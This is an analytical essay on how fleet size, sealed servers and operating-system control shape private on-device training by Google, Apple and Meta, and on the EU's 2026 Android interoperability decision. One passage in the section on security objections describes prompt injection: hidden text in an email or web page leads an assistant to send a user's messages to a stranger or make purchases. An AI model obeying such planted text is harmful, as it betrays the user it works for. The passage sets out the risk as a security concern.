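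The remaining possible motive is to harm rivals, and what the companies have published is weak evidence for or against it. Google published its algorithm, and both Google and Apple have released some of their code, including Apple's software for simulating federated training. A company trying to keep the method from its rivals would be unlikely to do this. But a company with a billion phones loses little by sharing the method, because a competitor that copies the code still lacks the phones to run it on.

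Training a keyboard's model on users' phones doesn't take data away from a competing keyboard. To harm rivals, a platform also has to restrict what they collect, or persuade a regulator to do so, and it could do either without federated learning. Meta's adoption is hard to explain as an attempt to entrench a phone platform, since Meta doesn't have one. Its adoption may have been partly defensive. Apple began to limit tracking by other companies' apps in 2021, which gave Meta more reason to look for ways to learn from users' data without collecting it.

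Federated learning may give Google and Apple an advantage over smaller companies, even if that was not why they adopted it.

### Whether people choose or pay for privacy

Platforms can compete on privacy only if customers care about it enough to change what they buy. Most people say in surveys that they care, but the results of experiments with real money are more complicated.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested how much shoppers at an American mall valued privacy. They gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and others a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could trace to them, then offered everyone the chance to swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the traceable card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Both groups faced the same choice,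 so people seem to value privacy much more when they already have it.

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Janice Tsai and colleagues tested whether showing shoppers privacy ratings affects where they buy. Volunteers bought batteries and a sex toy online, using a search engine that could show a privacy rating for each shop. Those who saw the ratings paid about 60 cents extra, on purchases of around $15, to buy from shops that protected privacy better. Those who did not see them mostly chose the lowest price.

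Both experiments involved small purchases, while a phone is a large one that people choose for many reasons. Neither experiment shows how many iPhone owners would have bought an Android phone if Apple had been less careful with their data. But both results suggest why a company might build privacy into its products by default and talk about it a lot.

User demand is hard to infer from the companies' default settings. Apple's system uses only devices whose owners have agreed to share data for analysis, whereas Gboard users can turn federated training off in the settings. A high participation rate in Gboard could mean that users approve of the training or that they have never opened that menu.

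### Why the models stay small

Even a company that wanted to replace all its server data could train models of at most 10 to 20 million parameters on phones. Daly and colleagues wrote in the 2025 revision of their paper that the phones' memory and processing power had become the main bottleneck.

Phones can now run far larger models. Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The phone keeps the larger model in storage and loads only the parts it needs for a given request, so between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time.

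Training a model demands much more of a phone than running it. To answer a request, the phone only has to read the parameters. To train, it also has to keep the intermediate results of each calculation, work out how every parameter should change, and send those changes back. At four bytes per parameter, an update for a model with 10 million parameters is 40 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. For a model with 3 billion parameters, every phone would have to send 12 gigabytes in every round. Compression helps, and so do methods that train only a small add-on to a large model, but Daly and colleagues thought that models with billions of parameters would still be impractical to train on phones.

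Google has since moved the training off the phones and into trusted execution environments on its servers. Each phone uploads its encrypted data to them once. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described model training in such environments as a promising frontier and said they were used mainly for analytics. By September 2026, according to the newer paper by Daly and colleagues, Google was using them to train Gboard models.

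The new method trained an English model in three weeks, while the competing method took two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people using the new model typed just as fast as the other group and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often, although the new model had a much stronger privacy guarantee.

However, the models have not become any bigger. The largest that Google had trained this way by September had 10 million parameters, which is within the old limit. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the sealed environment and faster connections between machines. A company can solve those problems with money and engineering, whereas it can do little about the memory in phones people already own. Nobody has yet shown that a company can train a large chatbot privately on its users' conversations.

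### Private answers without private training

Companies already use sealed servers to answer people's requests with large models. This is easy to confuse with private training because the hardware and the promises are similar, but a company can offer either without the other. In private answering, a server uses a finished model to respond to one person and does not keep the request, while private training uses many people's data to change the model.

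Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too difficult for an iPhone. The phone sends an encrypted request to a server that keeps nothing after answering, and Apple publishes the server's software so that outside researchers can check it. Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Yagnik promised in *Private AI Compute* (2025) that not even Google could see the data, and said Pixel phones would first use the service for the suggestions feature Magic Cue and for summaries of recordings. Meta also built a similar service for WhatsApp in 2025.

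The new Siri, which Apple presented in June 2026, relies on this arrangement. Easier requests stay on the phone and harder ones go to Private Cloud Compute. The most difficult, such as those that need several steps of reasoning or other software, go to a model that runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, while Apple describes it as one of its own models, developed with Google. Apple released its annual software updates in September and brought the new Siri to more languages in October, though not to the EU.

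Apple markets itself on privacy, so it has had to explain how it protects requests sent to Google's data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, telling reporters, "Your requests are completely private to you." Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved, even on Google's machines. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable record of all the Google hardware involved, and it can add entries to this record but not change old ones. For the most sensitive components, it requires proof from two independent suppliers that the software is genuine. Apple also said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer, so the first people to try the new Siri had to take some of them on trust.

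Apple trains these models on public, licensed and synthetic data, and on data from studies it runs for the purpose. It does not use its customers' private data or their interactions with its features. Apple gives up more here than in the keyboard case, because a company that stores conversations can use them to find and correct bad answers. This is probably the best evidence that Apple competes on privacy. But Apple also gets technology from Google, which does learn from conversations in its Gemini app, so iPhone owners may benefit from data collected from Gemini users.

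Companies can also learn what people use AI for without training on their requests. Since 2025, Apple has used differential privacy to collect trends in AI use from people who agree to share them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes Google's version, in which a language model inside a sealed server sorts people's data into categories, and the system releases only totals with random noise added.

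### What sealed servers change for companies without many phones

A company doesn't need a fleet of devices to answer users' requests privately. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with the necessary protections, and a company can rent them, as Apple now does from Google. The engineering is difficult, and Apple says nobody had previously combined the parts into a complete system that could work worldwide. But a chatbot company with enough money and staff could do the same.

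Phone makers also have the advantage of choosing which company's AI reaches their customers, and they would keep it even if they never learned anything from those customers' data. Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argues in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that whichever model Apple builds into the iPhone gets an enormous head start, much as Google's search engine did when Apple made it the default. Apple could still make that choice after it had fallen behind in AI.

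Private training still needs data from people's phones. Daly and colleagues compared Google's two systems on a Japanese keyboard model. The older system, which trained on the phones, used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices available at some point over 38 days. Most of the others never received a task. The newer system, which uses sealed servers, collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Sealed servers have therefore allowed Google to get more training data from the phones it already reaches.

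A smaller company would also benefit, because its app would only have to encrypt and upload some data, which takes far less time in the background than training, and its model would no longer have to fit on a phone. The company would still need enough users to detect the patterns they share despite the noise that protects each of them.

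## Whether a larger device fleet makes privacy cheaper

A larger fleet reduces the accuracy lost to privacy protection, up to a point. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's data, and a given amount of noise distorts a result less when more people contribute. The size of the benefit depends on who adds the noise and how often each phone takes part in training. With the settings Google uses for its keyboard, the benefit is large up to a few million devices per language and much smaller beyond about 20 million.

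### The formal guarantee

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), a revised version of a 2006 paper, gives the original definition of differential privacy. The definition compares the results that the same program would produce from two datasets that are identical except that one also includes one more person's data.

Google's keyboard team uses a version with two numbers, ε and δ. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outcomes,

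Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance without Alice's data. With ε = 0.1, her data can raise that chance to about 11%, and with ε = 1 to about 27%. With ε = 10, the chance could rise by a factor of 22,000, so the formula limits only very unlikely outcomes and not this one. The δ is a small allowance for failure, which Google sets at one in ten billion. For the keyboard, "one person's data" means everything on one phone.

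*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes ε = 10 as reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 as strong. Calling 10 reasonable seems generous, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000 (e^10). But the guarantee covers the worst case, and the paper cites tests suggesting that real models may leak less than their guarantees allow.

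### Noise from the server or from each phone

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users have turned on a feature. One person can change the number of "yes" answers by at most 1, so a trusted server can protect everyone by adding noise of about 1/ε to the count. When it divides by the number of users, n, the error in the share is about 1/(εn).

If users don't trust the server, each phone has to disguise its own answer. With ε = 1, a phone can report the truth 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. The server knows these odds and can correct for them on average, but the false answers never cancel exactly. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, cite proofs that the error in the count must then be on the order of √n/ε, whatever method the phones use. The error in the share is therefore about 1/(ε√n). With ε = 1 and the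 constants left out, this gives:

| Users | Error when a trusted server adds the noise | Error when each phone adds the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 10 million | 0.00001 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |

A company with a trusted server gains almost nothing here from having more than 10,000 users. If those users are a sample from a larger population, sampling error can reach half a percentage point, which is 50 times the error from the privacy noise. A company without a trusted server would need 100 million users to be as accurate as one with a trusted server and 10,000 users. Cheu and colleagues observed that only large corporations with billions of users, such as Apple and Google, had adopted the approach that needs no trusted server.

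They also suggested a workaround, in which an independent service shuffles all the answers before the company receives them, so the company can't tell which phone sent which answer. Because each answer is hidden among the others, each phone has to disguise its answer far less often, and the error falls almost to what it would be with a trusted server. Several organisations can run the shuffling service together, and it protects users as long as one of them is honest. A small company could arrange this for simple counts.

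Training a model is much harder because an update contains millions of numbers. Duchi and Rogers (2019) show in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* that when each phone protects a list of d numbers with ε = 1, privacy multiplies the average squared error by about d. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) expresses a similar result as a loss of data, with n people providing only about as much information as nε²/d people would without privacy. By that measure, with ε = 1, 10 million phones training one of Google's smaller keyboard models, which has 2.4 million parameters, would provide about as much information as four phones without privacy.

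No company has enough phones to overcome this, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls such protection "currently not practical" for training across consumer devices. Adding a little noise on each phone before secure aggregation works better, but the best training methods need one party to remember the noise from earlier rounds, which is difficult across phones. In their review of federated learning, Daly and colleagues found that models trained with noise added on phones before secure aggregation still performed noticeably worse than models trained with noise added by the server. The relevant fleet size for model training is therefore the number of devices a company needs when its server, or a sealed processor, adds the noise.

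### How often each phone takes part

A training run lasts thousands of rounds, and each round a phone joins reveals a little more about its data. In the Gboard study by Xu and colleagues, at least 6,500 phones contributed to each round. The server added noise with a standard deviation 7 times the cap on one phone's update, a ratio called the noise multiplier, z.

The study measures privacy loss mainly with ρ, which comes from a variant of the definition suited to this kind of noise. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, the losses simply add up, and the total for a phone is

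ρ = turns / (2z²)

With z = 7, each turn costs about 0.01. The company therefore wants each phone to take as few turns as possible, and the way to do this is to make it wait until all the others have had theirs. The longest possible gap between a phone's turns, in rounds, is the population divided by 6,500. For a training run of 3,000 rounds, this gives:

| Devices | Longest possible gap | Most turns per device | ρ | Approximate ε |
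|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 rounds | 200 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 million | 153 rounds | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 16.6 million | 2,553 rounds | 2 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

The last column is based on conversions Google has published for similar values of ρ. The company with 100,000 devices could match the ρ of the largest fleet, but it would need ten times as much noise, and its model would be worse.

The number of phones in each round also matters. On several keyboard tasks, Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones with z = 0.54 produced about as good a model as 6,500 phones with z = 7, with the same noise per phone. But a phone in the smaller group loses 169 times as much privacy each time it takes part. Phones in the larger group take part 13 times as often, so a phone in the smaller group still loses 13 times as much privacy overall.

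In general, for equal noise per phone, the privacy loss ρ is proportional to the number of rounds divided by the product of the population and the group size. A company that doubles its fleet can halve its privacy loss, or cut it to a quarter if it also doubles the group size.

### How Google's algorithm differs

This arithmetic is simplified, because Google does not add independent noise in each round. A model trained for 3,000 rounds contains the sum of 3,000 updates and their noise. If the noise were independent, it would partly cancel, but the total would still be about 55 times the noise of a single round.

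The algorithm in the Gboard study, DP-FTRL, makes the noise from different rounds cancel more reliably. Its standard version uses a binary tree to group the rounds into pairs, fours, eights and so on, and adds noise to each group's subtotal. It can then compute the running total after any of the 3,000 rounds by adding at most 12 noisy subtotals, so the total noise is about 3.5 times that of a single subtotal instead of 55 times.

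The drawback is that each update now enters about a dozen subtotals, and each subtotal reveals something about the update. For a phone that takes three turns, the simple formula gives a ρ of 0.03. With at most three turns per phone, Xu and colleagues reported 0.35 for a model trained in Spain and 0.45 for one trained in Brazil. The table above therefore shows roughly how privacy loss changes with fleet size, but real losses at z = 7 were more than ten times higher.

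Google accepted this because its server can't pick phones at random and has to take whichever are available. The usual method with independent noise relies for its strong guarantees on random selection, which hides whose data went into a round.

Newer algorithms have reduced the penalty. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports a case in which a better way of cancelling noise cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged. Xu and Zhang report that in Spain, changing only the algorithm reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42. Smaller companies can also use these published improvements.

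### What happened in different countries

Google trains a separate keyboard model for each language and often for each country, which makes it possible to compare populations of different sizes. These are some of the next-word models in the 2023 study, all with z = 7 and 6,500 phones per round:

| Model | Estimated devices | Rounds | Actual gap | Most turns | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
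| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 170 | 6 | 1.14 |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

Portugal has the fewest devices and, as one would expect, the weakest privacy. Among the other countries, fleet size and privacy are loosely related. Spain had stronger privacy than the United States, though it had a third as many phones.

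The main reason is that Google can't easily control how often a phone takes part. Its server keeps no list of devices, so each phone runs a timer and stays out of training until the timer expires. In the US the timer was 48 hours, which produced a gap of 371 rounds between a phone's turns, when a gap of about 2,000 was possible. In Spain the timer was 144 hours. Google later trained another US model with a 144-hour timer and about half as many rounds, and ρ fell from 1.31 to 0.25. These changes improved American users' privacy more than millions of extra phones would have.

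Fleet size began to matter more when Google aimed for very strong privacy. In 2024 Xu and Zhang announced that a Brazilian model had reached an ε of 0.994. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, and none took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Portugal doesn't have enough phones for this. When McMahan and colleagues raised the number of phones per round there from 3,000 to 6,000, ε fell to 8.19. The Portuguese and Brazilian models predicted the next word about equally well, with accuracies of 13.7% and 14.0%, but the privacy guarantee for users in Portugal was much weaker.

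The sealed-server system that Google introduced in 2026 solves most of the scheduling problem because it can decide when to use each phone's upload. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, Daly and colleagues found that this reduced the maximum number of turns from 8 to 3 and increased the gap from 561 rounds to 1,822. With perfect scheduling, about 3.6 million phones would have been enough for the old 561-round gap, so a company that can build the new system needs about a third as many phones as Google's old system did to get the same gap.

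### Where the advantage runs out

If each of 3,000 rounds uses 6,500 phones, a fleet of 19.5 million is large enough that no phone has to take part more than once. Beyond that size, more phones reduce privacy loss only if the company uses larger groups in each round. Larger groups improve the balance between useful information and noise, but Daly and colleagues note that they speed up learning by less and less as they grow. A company that has already reached an ε of 1 has little reason to go much lower, though it can give up some of the spare privacy to train with less noise.

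Google's advantage is also smaller than its total user count suggests, because its devices are split between languages. Its keyboard had billions of users worldwide, but only an estimated 830,000 devices were available for its model in Portugal. A local competitor with a million suitable phones would have had a larger fleet. Google can combine countries when their languages are similar enough. It trained one Spanish model on devices from several Latin American countries, again with an ε of 0.994, and launched it in five of them. Smaller companies might also pool their users, though they would need one another's cooperation.

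Public data reduces the private training a company needs. Xu and colleagues found that training their models on public web text first saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. In the simplified example, a company with a million devices could then stop after 2,000 rounds instead of 3,000. Each phone would take at most 14 turns instead of 20, and ρ would fall from 0.2 to 0.14. After a while, though, more training on public text no longer improved the final model.

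A small company can also train more slowly. If it has 100,000 phones and each can train once a night, the 200 turns in the example would take 200 nights. Using 13,000 phones per round instead of 6,500 and doubling the noise would cut ρ from 2 to about 1, but training would then take more than a year, longer than most companies would want to wait for a keyboard update.

Training on sealed servers would avoid most of the wait. The company could use data from 50,000 of its 100,000 phones in every round and raise the noise in proportion. By the simplified formula, ρ would be about 0.26, close to the figure for ordinary training with a million phones. The company could therefore make up for much of its smaller fleet by paying for much more computing, provided that 100,000 people's typing contained enough variety to train a good model.

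The easiest option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Google has released models with an ε of up to 13.69, and in 2023 it was still replacing older keyboard models that had no formal guarantee. Customers can't see ε, so a small company would probably lose few of them by choosing an ε of 10 instead of 1. It would be much worse off if a regulator or a platform required an ε of 1, since Google can meet that standard in Brazil but has not met it even in Spain.

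### How much more data improves a product

A bigger fleet is worth having only if the product gets better with more people's data. The Gboard study suggests that a keyboard may not need a very large fleet to improve. In five European countries, Google compared its new models with the simpler ones they replaced. Next-word accuracy rose by 7.8% in Portugal, 7.7% in Britain, 8.5% in France, 9.9% in Italy and 12.5% in Germany. Portugal had between a quarter and a third as many devices as the others, but its users gained about as much as users in Britain and France. The new models were also of a better type, so these figures don't isolate the effect of user data.

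Some user data is still very useful. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that adapting small models to what users type improves important measures of keyboard performance by 3% to 13%. They also had a large language model, with no access to users' messages, invent realistic phone conversations. A model first trained on these conversations had 22.8% better next-word accuracy than one first trained on ordinary web text. But most of this lead disappeared once both models had also trained on users' phones, and Xu and Zhang still considered training on phones critical. A company with no users is therefore at a disadvantage, though one with a million may not be far behind Google.

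Google's live test of its 2026 system is less informative about the value of extra data, because the new model's stronger privacy guarantee may have offset any benefit from reaching more phones.

Search engines are a harder case because people search for so many different things. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that results became less accurate when search engines kept their logs for less time. In *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi used data from Yahoo and found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, especially when the search engine knew more about those people. Both findings may be right, because old logs add little for a popular query that thousands of people make every day, whereas a search engine may have only a few examples of a rare query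 to learn from.

Research on Amazon's sales forecasts also suggests that the kind of data matters. Patrick Bajari and colleagues found in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019) that forecasts for a product improved as Amazon collected a longer sales history for it, though the gains diminished. Having more products in the same category made little difference.

Differential privacy makes fleet size matter more for learning rare behaviour, because it is designed to hide whatever only a few people do. Suppose a new word must appear on at least 100 phones to stand out from the noise, and one person in 50,000 types it. A company with a million phones would find it on about 20 of them and could not learn it, while a company with 20 million would find it on about 400. The smaller company's keyboard might suggest "birthday" after "happy" as reliably as Google's, but it would take longer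 to learn new slang and might never learn an unusual surname.

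## Whether control of the operating system matters more than the number of devices

A company with a popular app can train models on phones almost as well as Google and Apple can. But unlike the owner of the operating system, it can't see everything else on the phone or add new software without asking people to install it. Having more users doesn't make up for this. These limits matter little for a keyboard, which only needs to see what people type into it, but they matter a great deal for an AI assistant that has to find a flight number in somebody's email and send it to their partner.

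### Training in the background

An app can train a model while the phone's owner sleeps. Android's job scheduler is open to any developer and can hold work until the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The Google system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019 used this same scheduler. Since that year, iPhone apps have also been able to request longer periods of background time, optionally only while the phone is charging, and Apple has named model training as a suitable use.

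Both systems decide when the work actually runs, and both limit it:

| | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one task | Normally up to 10 minutes, after which the app has to schedule another | Usually several minutes, ending early if the owner picks up the phone |
| How often an app gets a turn | Less often if the owner rarely opens it | At the system's discretion, partly according to how recently the owner used it |
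| If the owner shuts the app down | A "force stop" in the settings cancels its background work until the owner opens it again | Swiping the app away does the same |

Some Android phone makers add stricter limits to save battery.

A round of federated training is short enough to finish while an app is running. In the typical run that Avent and colleagues describe, each round works out to between one and a half and three minutes. Meta already trains models from inside its own apps. Uploading data to sealed servers takes even less time.

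The limits affect whose data an app can learn from. If people open an app once a month, it gets little background time on their phones, so its model will learn mostly from its heaviest users. The limits are a bigger obstacle for software that has to run constantly. For this reason, the academics who designed the contact-tracing protocol could not make it work without Apple and Google. A company whose assistant waits for a spoken phrase has the same problem.

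### What the system's owner can see

Android and iOS keep each app's files separate from every other app's. An app can request access to someone's contacts, photos or location, but even a music app with a billion users ordinarily can't see what those people play in a competing app. Ji and colleagues describe a model that chooses between music apps. Apple could train it because Siri receives the user's request before any of those apps does.

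Google has a similar advantage on Android. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google's services can search data from many apps in one place, through a component called AppSearch. If somebody's partner sends a message asking about a flight, the phone can suggest the flight number from a confirmation in the email app. A company that makes only a messaging app couldn't suggest the number, because it doesn't have the email. Apple's new Siri indexes its user's communications and other data, according to a French interview with Apple executive Greg Joswiak reported in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

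The operating system's owner also decides what comes with the phone. One example is Federated Compute, Google's software for federated training on Android. Bayton's *com.google.android.federatedcompute*, an entry in a catalogue of Android software, lists it on devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Motorola and many other brands. The software has no user interface, and Google can update it without waiting for a new version of Android. A competitor would have to persuade people to install its app or make a deal with each phone maker.

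### Google's offer to outside companies

For a time Google planned to let other companies use Federated Compute. It was part of On-Device Personalization, which belonged to Privacy Sandbox, Google's programme for replacing some of the tracking behind online advertising. Google's *On-Device Personalization* describes the design.

Suppose a retailer wanted a model that predicts which products a person would like to see. The retailer's code would run on the phone in an isolated process with no access to the network or the phone's storage. Google would control what data entered and left that process through a second process of its own. The phone would train the retailer's model and send an encrypted update to a trusted execution environment at a public cloud provider. There, open-source code written by Google would combine the updates and add noise, and the retailer would receive a differentially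 private model. The retailer would not see anyone's data, nor would it know which products its model had selected for a particular person unless that person dealt with the retailer directly.

Google invited companies to discuss pilots in the first half of 2025 and planned to start bringing the training feature to phones with Android 13 or later in the third quarter. On 17 October it retired On-Device Personalization. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced the end of ten technologies at once. He cited low adoption and companies' feedback about their expected value, but gave no figures for any of the technologies.

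Low adoption is weak evidence in this case because few companies would have rebuilt a product around the system in the time available. By Google's timetable, they had at most three and a half months between the start of the rollout and the system's retirement, and Google's explainer still described it as "an early stage research proposal".

They may not have wanted it anyway. In the same announcement, Chavez confirmed that Chrome would keep its existing approach to third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites. Android also still had its advertising identifier, which serves a similar purpose in apps. A company that can collect raw data about individuals has little reason to switch to a system that gives it only a noisy model, especially if its engineers can't look at examples when the model goes wrong. A preference for raw data may therefore largely explain the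 lack of demand. But Meta had built its own federated learning system, which suggests that the technique was useful to at least one other company.

The terms were also demanding. Google wrote the code that combined the updates and the software that enforced the rules on the phone, and it was considering a cap on how much of a phone's resources each company could use. But Google accepts rather similar conditions for its own keyboard, including differential privacy and published server code. The important difference is that Google could change the system or shut it down, as it soon did, and companies that relied on it could not prevent this. Cautious companies had a good reason to wait, and to Google their waiting would also have looked like low adoption.

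Access to raw data seems the most likely main cause, because it would have kept adoption low even on generous terms. It also makes Google's offer a weak test of whether rivals would train on phones if they had to.

Federated Compute is still on people's phones. Chavez did not mention it by name, and Bayton's catalogue lists it on Pixel and Samsung devices with Android 17 in November 2026. The catalogue shows only that the software is installed, not whether Google trains anything with it.

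### The Android decision of July 2026

Nine months after Google withdrew this offer, the European Commission ordered it to open other parts of Android under Article 6(7) of the DMA, an interoperability duty that requires gatekeepers to give access free of charge. Ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, but the Commission opened this proceeding in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on 16 July, together with one on Google's search data. The Android decision is binding, but this kind of proceeding does not judge whether Google has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

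The Commission argues that Android gives Gemini, Google's assistant, abilities that other assistants can't get. The decision covers 11 features. Google must open six of them to any app and may set conditions for the other five (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*).

| Feature | What another company's assistant could do | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open over the current screen after a long press | Any app |
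| Wake-word detection | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the display is off | Any app |
| Ambient data | Use live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Any app |
| Google's on-device models | Use the models built into Android as effectively as Google's services do | Any app |
| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware and background access as Google's | Any app |
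| Background execution | Work in the background under the same rules as Google's apps | Any app |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and choose to share | Conditions |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions based on what is on the screen or where the user is | Conditions |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Conditions |
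| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate window by imitating the user | Conditions |
| System integration | Change settings, such as the display's brightness | Conditions |

Google must make nearly all of this available with Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers. If Google adds something new to one of these features for its own services, it must offer it to others at the same time.

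The decision applies only in the EU. BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Omdia that people use about 5 billion Android phones and iPhones worldwide, 427 million of which come under EU rules. Android has about 60% of European users, so the decision should reach around 250 million phones, or one in twenty of the world's total. Extra devices add little to a keyboard model's privacy beyond about 20 million, which is far fewer than the decision should reach, though the phones are split among Europe's many languages.

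### Whether a rival could train on the phone

None of the 11 features gives other companies a right to train models. The European Commission says that other companies will be able to "install, run and use" their own models on the phone, and its examples are all finished models that translate, summarise or recognise speech. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that compares the draft with the final measures, notes an exception for functions that only internal parts of the operating system can use. Google could try to rely on that exception if a competitor asked for the training tools inside Android. Nothing in the Commission's account obliges Google to reopen Federated Compute to outsiders or to combine other companies' updates on its servers.

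The draft did mention a right to customise the models built into Android. Developers often customise a model by adding a small set of extra parameters, but they can train these on their own servers and then load them onto the phone.

A determined company could still assemble a training system from the features in the table. Its assistant would read data from other apps with the user's consent and keep useful examples on the phone. At night it would train a small model on them, under the same background rules as Google's apps, and send the update to the company's own server for secure aggregation. The company would have to build everything except the access to the phone, much as Meta did. It could then learn from data across apps, which Meta's system can't do because it runs inside Meta's own apps.

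Companies seem more likely to use the access to collect data on their servers. Most assistants have to upload much of what they read to answer a request. The decision does not require companies to process data on the device, and a company that has already received someone's calendar has less reason to build a system that learns from it without seeing it. The GDPR still limits what the company may keep and reuse. But the immediate effect of the decision will probably be to let more companies read and act on private data, and it may not lead to more training on phones.

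### Who decides which assistants are safe

For the five features with conditions, Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. Assistant providers can then apply to Google or an approved independent certifier for certification, and should get an answer within four weeks.

The draft did not contain this system, and Wolters Kluwer's analysis is highly critical of it. The five features are the ones a competing assistant needs most. Google will define much of what an assistant has to prove, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a standard so vague that the Commission will find it hard to check. Google also approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The Commission had earlier insisted, when dealing with Apple's duties under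 the same article, that a gatekeeper could not decide for itself which companies to trust. The Open Markets Institute, where Colville works, had urged the Commission to stand by its draft.

These objections are serious, but Google has less freedom than they suggest. According to Bologa, Google's own services must meet the same conditions, and users can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone. The waiver gives a rejected company another way to reach people, unless Google deters them with excessive warnings. The four-week limit should also prevent Google from leaving applications undecided.

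### Google's and Apple's security objections

Google thinks the decision gives away too much. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who head Android security, write that the final measures undermine the system's foundations. MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026) summarises the main dangers in their post as fraud, malware and breaches of privacy. Google wants to keep working with phone makers to vet any assistant that uses the microphone, camera, screen or device controls. It also warns that scammers could talk people into using the waiver.

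There is a real risk behind this, known as prompt injection, in which an assistant mistakes hidden text in an email or web page for its user's instructions. An assistant that only answers questions might then give a bad answer, but one that can read messages and operate a shopping app might send the messages to a stranger or buy something.

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* adds that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, because phone makers vet them. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's argument that Android is already open to other services. This argument is not very persuasive, because an assistant that needs separate approval from Samsung, Xiaomi and Motorola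 is in a much weaker position than Gemini.

Apple objected too. In its response to the April draft, Apple (2026) makes several points that do not depend on who owns the phone:

- People can't keep track of permissions that several assistants hold at once and use all the time, so a consent screen protects them less than it appears to.
- Encryption does not protect data from an assistant that has permission to read it.
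- A phone has limited memory and battery, and somebody has to decide what happens when three companies' models want to run together.

Apple proposes that the operating system include its own trusted agent. A competing assistant would pass the user's request to this agent, which would find the data or carry out the action while watching for attacks. The competitor could then offer a similar service without reading everything on the phone.

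This might well be safer, but it would also let the owner of the operating system control what every competitor can do. If Apple's agent could not handle some kind of request, no other company could offer that feature either. Apple says that app developers lack the system owner's incentive to protect users. That is partly true, since Apple would lose customers if iPhones became unsafe, but a company whose assistant leaked people's messages would lose customers too. The owner also has a financial interest in keeping its own assistant ahead of its competitors'.

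The final decision addresses some of Apple's objections to the draft. Apple had complained that Google would have no way to shut out bad actors, and Google can now refuse or suspend an assistant's certification. But that power covers only the five features with conditions. Any app can ask for live access to the microphone, camera and screen, and the Commission turned down Google's request to restrict this access, though Google may ask again. Apple's point about consent is strongest here. Bologa, who supports opening phones to competitors, also worries that people may understand why an assistant needs to listen to a conversation without knowing whether it will keep the recording secure.

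### Apple keeps the new Siri out of the EU

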